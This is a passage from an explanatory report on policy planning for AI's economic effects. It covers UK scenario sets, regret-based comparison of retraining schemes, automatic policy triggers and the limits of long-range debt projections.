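The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have equally capable AI, but people stay involved in most tasks in the first, while firms push them out in the second. If a retraining scheme works in the first and fails in the second, its success depends on what employers do with AI, so nobody could tell from benchmark scores that it was about to fail. The scenarios leave out any response by the UK government, so officials can add the policy they want to test.

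The office built its original set in 2023 from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new set has six uncertainties, because the office now treats job losses separately from adoption.

The scenarios focus on broad outcomes by 2030, rather than on particular AI models, so that they stay relevant while the technology changes quickly. Each has a short outlook to 2040, with a warning that outcomes become significantly more uncertain. In the Slow Burn outlook, AI's economic legacy could resemble that of 1990s information technology, or a new kind of AI could catch institutions off guard. The office's experience also supports a near end date. It published the 2023 set in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later, after large changes in AI and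 geopolitics.

A policy that passes all five tests could still fail in a future the scenarios leave out. Even the lowest capability score represents AI much better than today's, so no scenario covers progress stopping in 2026. The office also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it acknowledges that law, culture or limited access could prevent this.

### Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

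Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed a method called *robust decision making*. They run a policy through many possible futures, look for the ones in which it does badly, change the policy to fix those weaknesses and test it again. They want a policy that does acceptably in most futures, even if it is the best one in only a few. Analysts usually start with a forecast instead and look for the policy that does best if it comes true.

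Governments can compare policies by *regret*, the difference between what a policy costs in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have cost. Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare for job losses from AI. It can wait, start a small scheme that it can expand later, or build a full scheme now. The table uses invented numbers to show the total cost of each choice in billions of dollars, including the harm to workers who get no help, with the regret in brackets.

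| Policy | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 60 (30) | 200 (130) | 130 |
| Small scheme | 10 (10) | 30 (0) | 80 (10) | 10 |
| Full scheme | 70 (70) | 60 (30) | 70 (0) | 70 |

The small scheme is the best choice only if progress is moderate, but it never costs more than $10 billion above the best choice. Three people with very different views about AI would all pick it if they wanted the lowest expected cost:

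| Chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress | Wait | Small scheme | Full scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 25%, 5% | 25 | 18.5 | 67.5 |
| 39%, 47%, 14% (economists in the Karger survey) | 56 | 29 | 65 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 138 | 58 | 67 |

The small scheme has the lowest expected cost whenever slow and rapid progress each have less than a 75% chance, so the three people don't have to settle their argument about AI before they act.

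This depends on the government being able to expand the scheme quickly. If it couldn't, and the small scheme cost $190 billion under rapid progress instead of $80 billion, the small scheme's largest regret would be $120 billion. A government minimising its largest regret would then build the full scheme. The small scheme would still have the lower expected cost under the economists' probabilities, but the full scheme would have the lower expected cost for the person who expects rapid progress, so the choice would again depend on the probabilities.

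Dynan and colleagues describe an option close to the small scheme but don't recommend it. The government could start a modernized version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, on a limited scale. It could also buy a modest amount of company shares, so that the public owns part of the gains if income shifts to capital. They say that whether such insurance is appropriate depends partly on what it would cost if AI turns out to be less disruptive. They think the cost might not be large, but they didn't estimate it. The regret table shows why it is worth estimating both that cost and how fast the programme could grow.

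### Does leaving out probabilities hide assumptions?

Critics of scenario planning can object that every choice implies probabilities, even if nobody writes them down. In the example, waiting can be the cheapest choice only if slow progress has at least a 75% chance, so a minister who waits and says that nobody can know the future is still acting as if slow progress were likely. Choosing the scenarios also requires a judgement about probability, because calling a future plausible means giving it more than a negligible chance.

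A good objection to scenarios without numbers is that departments may interpret them differently. One department could take "widespread" job losses to mean 5% of workers and another 25%, and their plans wouldn't fit together.

It works less well against robust decision making, which puts numbers on everything except the chance of each future. Analysts can then calculate how likely a future would have to be before the choice changes, such as the 75% above, and let readers judge whether it is that likely. Judging whether slow progress is at least 75% likely is much easier than deciding whether its chance is 39% or 45%. The costs and the list of futures are still assumptions, and an analyst could choose them to get a particular answer. But anyone who sees the table can dispute an entry, while a minister's private hunch is harder to dispute.

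### When to revise a projection

A government can also decide in advance which events would change its plans. Dynan and colleagues raise the possibility of automatic triggers, such as worker assistance that begins when unemployment stays above a set level, or stock purchases that begin when capital's share of income passes a set threshold. Political decisions can come too late. Much of the policy debate about the surge of Chinese imports in the 2000s happened after the damage to workers had become entrenched. Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

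An indicator can help distinguish between scenarios only if its value would differ between them. In the adoption curves fitted earlier to the Census data, ceilings of 40% and 100% gave almost the same share of firms using AI at the end of 2027, so a review then would do little to show which ceiling is more accurate. A share clearly above 40% would rule out the lower ceiling. The curve with a 100% ceiling passes 40% in late 2028, and the curve with a 60% ceiling passes it in spring 2029. A modeller could therefore schedule a review for mid-2029 and bring it forward if the share passes 40% sooner.

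Triggers can also go off for reasons unrelated to AI. CBO gives a two-thirds chance that unemployment in 2026 will be between 3.9% and 5.4%. If unemployment is equally likely to land above or below that range, a trigger set at 5.5% has nearly a one-in-six chance of going off that year even without job losses from AI. This is acceptable for unemployment support, since people need it however they lost their jobs. But a rise in unemployment unrelated to AI would be a poor reason to start buying company shares for a permanent public fund. Requiring unemployment to stay above the threshold for several months reduces false alarms but delays help.

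The indicator's definition must also stay the same, or the trigger needs a rule for converting the new series into the old one. The Census Bureau's wording change in November 2025 raised reported AI use by about seven percentage points within weeks, enough by itself to set off a badly designed trigger.

### Asking for more than the models provide

A pension fund might want a single value for the size of the economy in 2050, or a treasury for the level of debt, but such values can vary a lot even with a fixed AI effect. In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, with 0.5 points of extra growth, debt in 2056 is 136% of GDP. It is about 124% if interest rates don't rise, and about 166% if Congress keeps spending in step with the economy. All three are well above today's 101%, so the projection supports the claim that this much extra growth wouldn't stop debt from rising. A treasury can't use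 it to decide how much to borrow in 2050, and the record of earlier projections gives no reason to expect that anyone could project debt accurately enough for that.

Precise probabilities are hard to assign to whole scenarios. Each UK scenario combines outcomes for six uncertainties, and its probability depends heavily on how those outcomes are related, which nobody has measured. If each outcome had a 50% chance, the scenario would have a 1.6% chance if the outcomes were independent and a 50% chance if they always occurred together. The UK scenarios also overlap, and the real future could move from one to another, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. Dynan and colleagues say that assigning probabilities to their scenarios would be exceedingly difficult.

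Rough probabilities for clearly separate outcomes are still useful, as the regret example shows, but relying on small differences between those probabilities is a mistake. It would take about 170 comparable forecasts to tell from results whether a forecaster's "15%" should have been 10%, and a projection for 2050 can be checked against only one outcome.

To claim that a policy will stop working after a specific date, such as 2035, a modeller needs even more information: when AI will reach a certain level, how soon firms and institutions will respond, and how their response will weaken the policy. Even the first is uncertain, since the projected date for a 2,000-hour task horizon moved by almost three years depending on the doubling time chosen. None of the fiscal studies above estimates how a policy's effectiveness changes with its start year, and the *AI Futures* simulations simply assumed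 that choices become hard to reverse by about 2035.

There can still be good reasons to act early. Dynan and colleagues warn that if most of the gains go to capital owners, those owners may become powerful enough to block later reforms. Reform would then get harder each year, with no clear deadline. A government can plan for this by working out how long a programme takes to set up. If setup takes two years, the government should start when an indicator suggests that people could need the programme within two years, whether that happens in 2028 or 2038.
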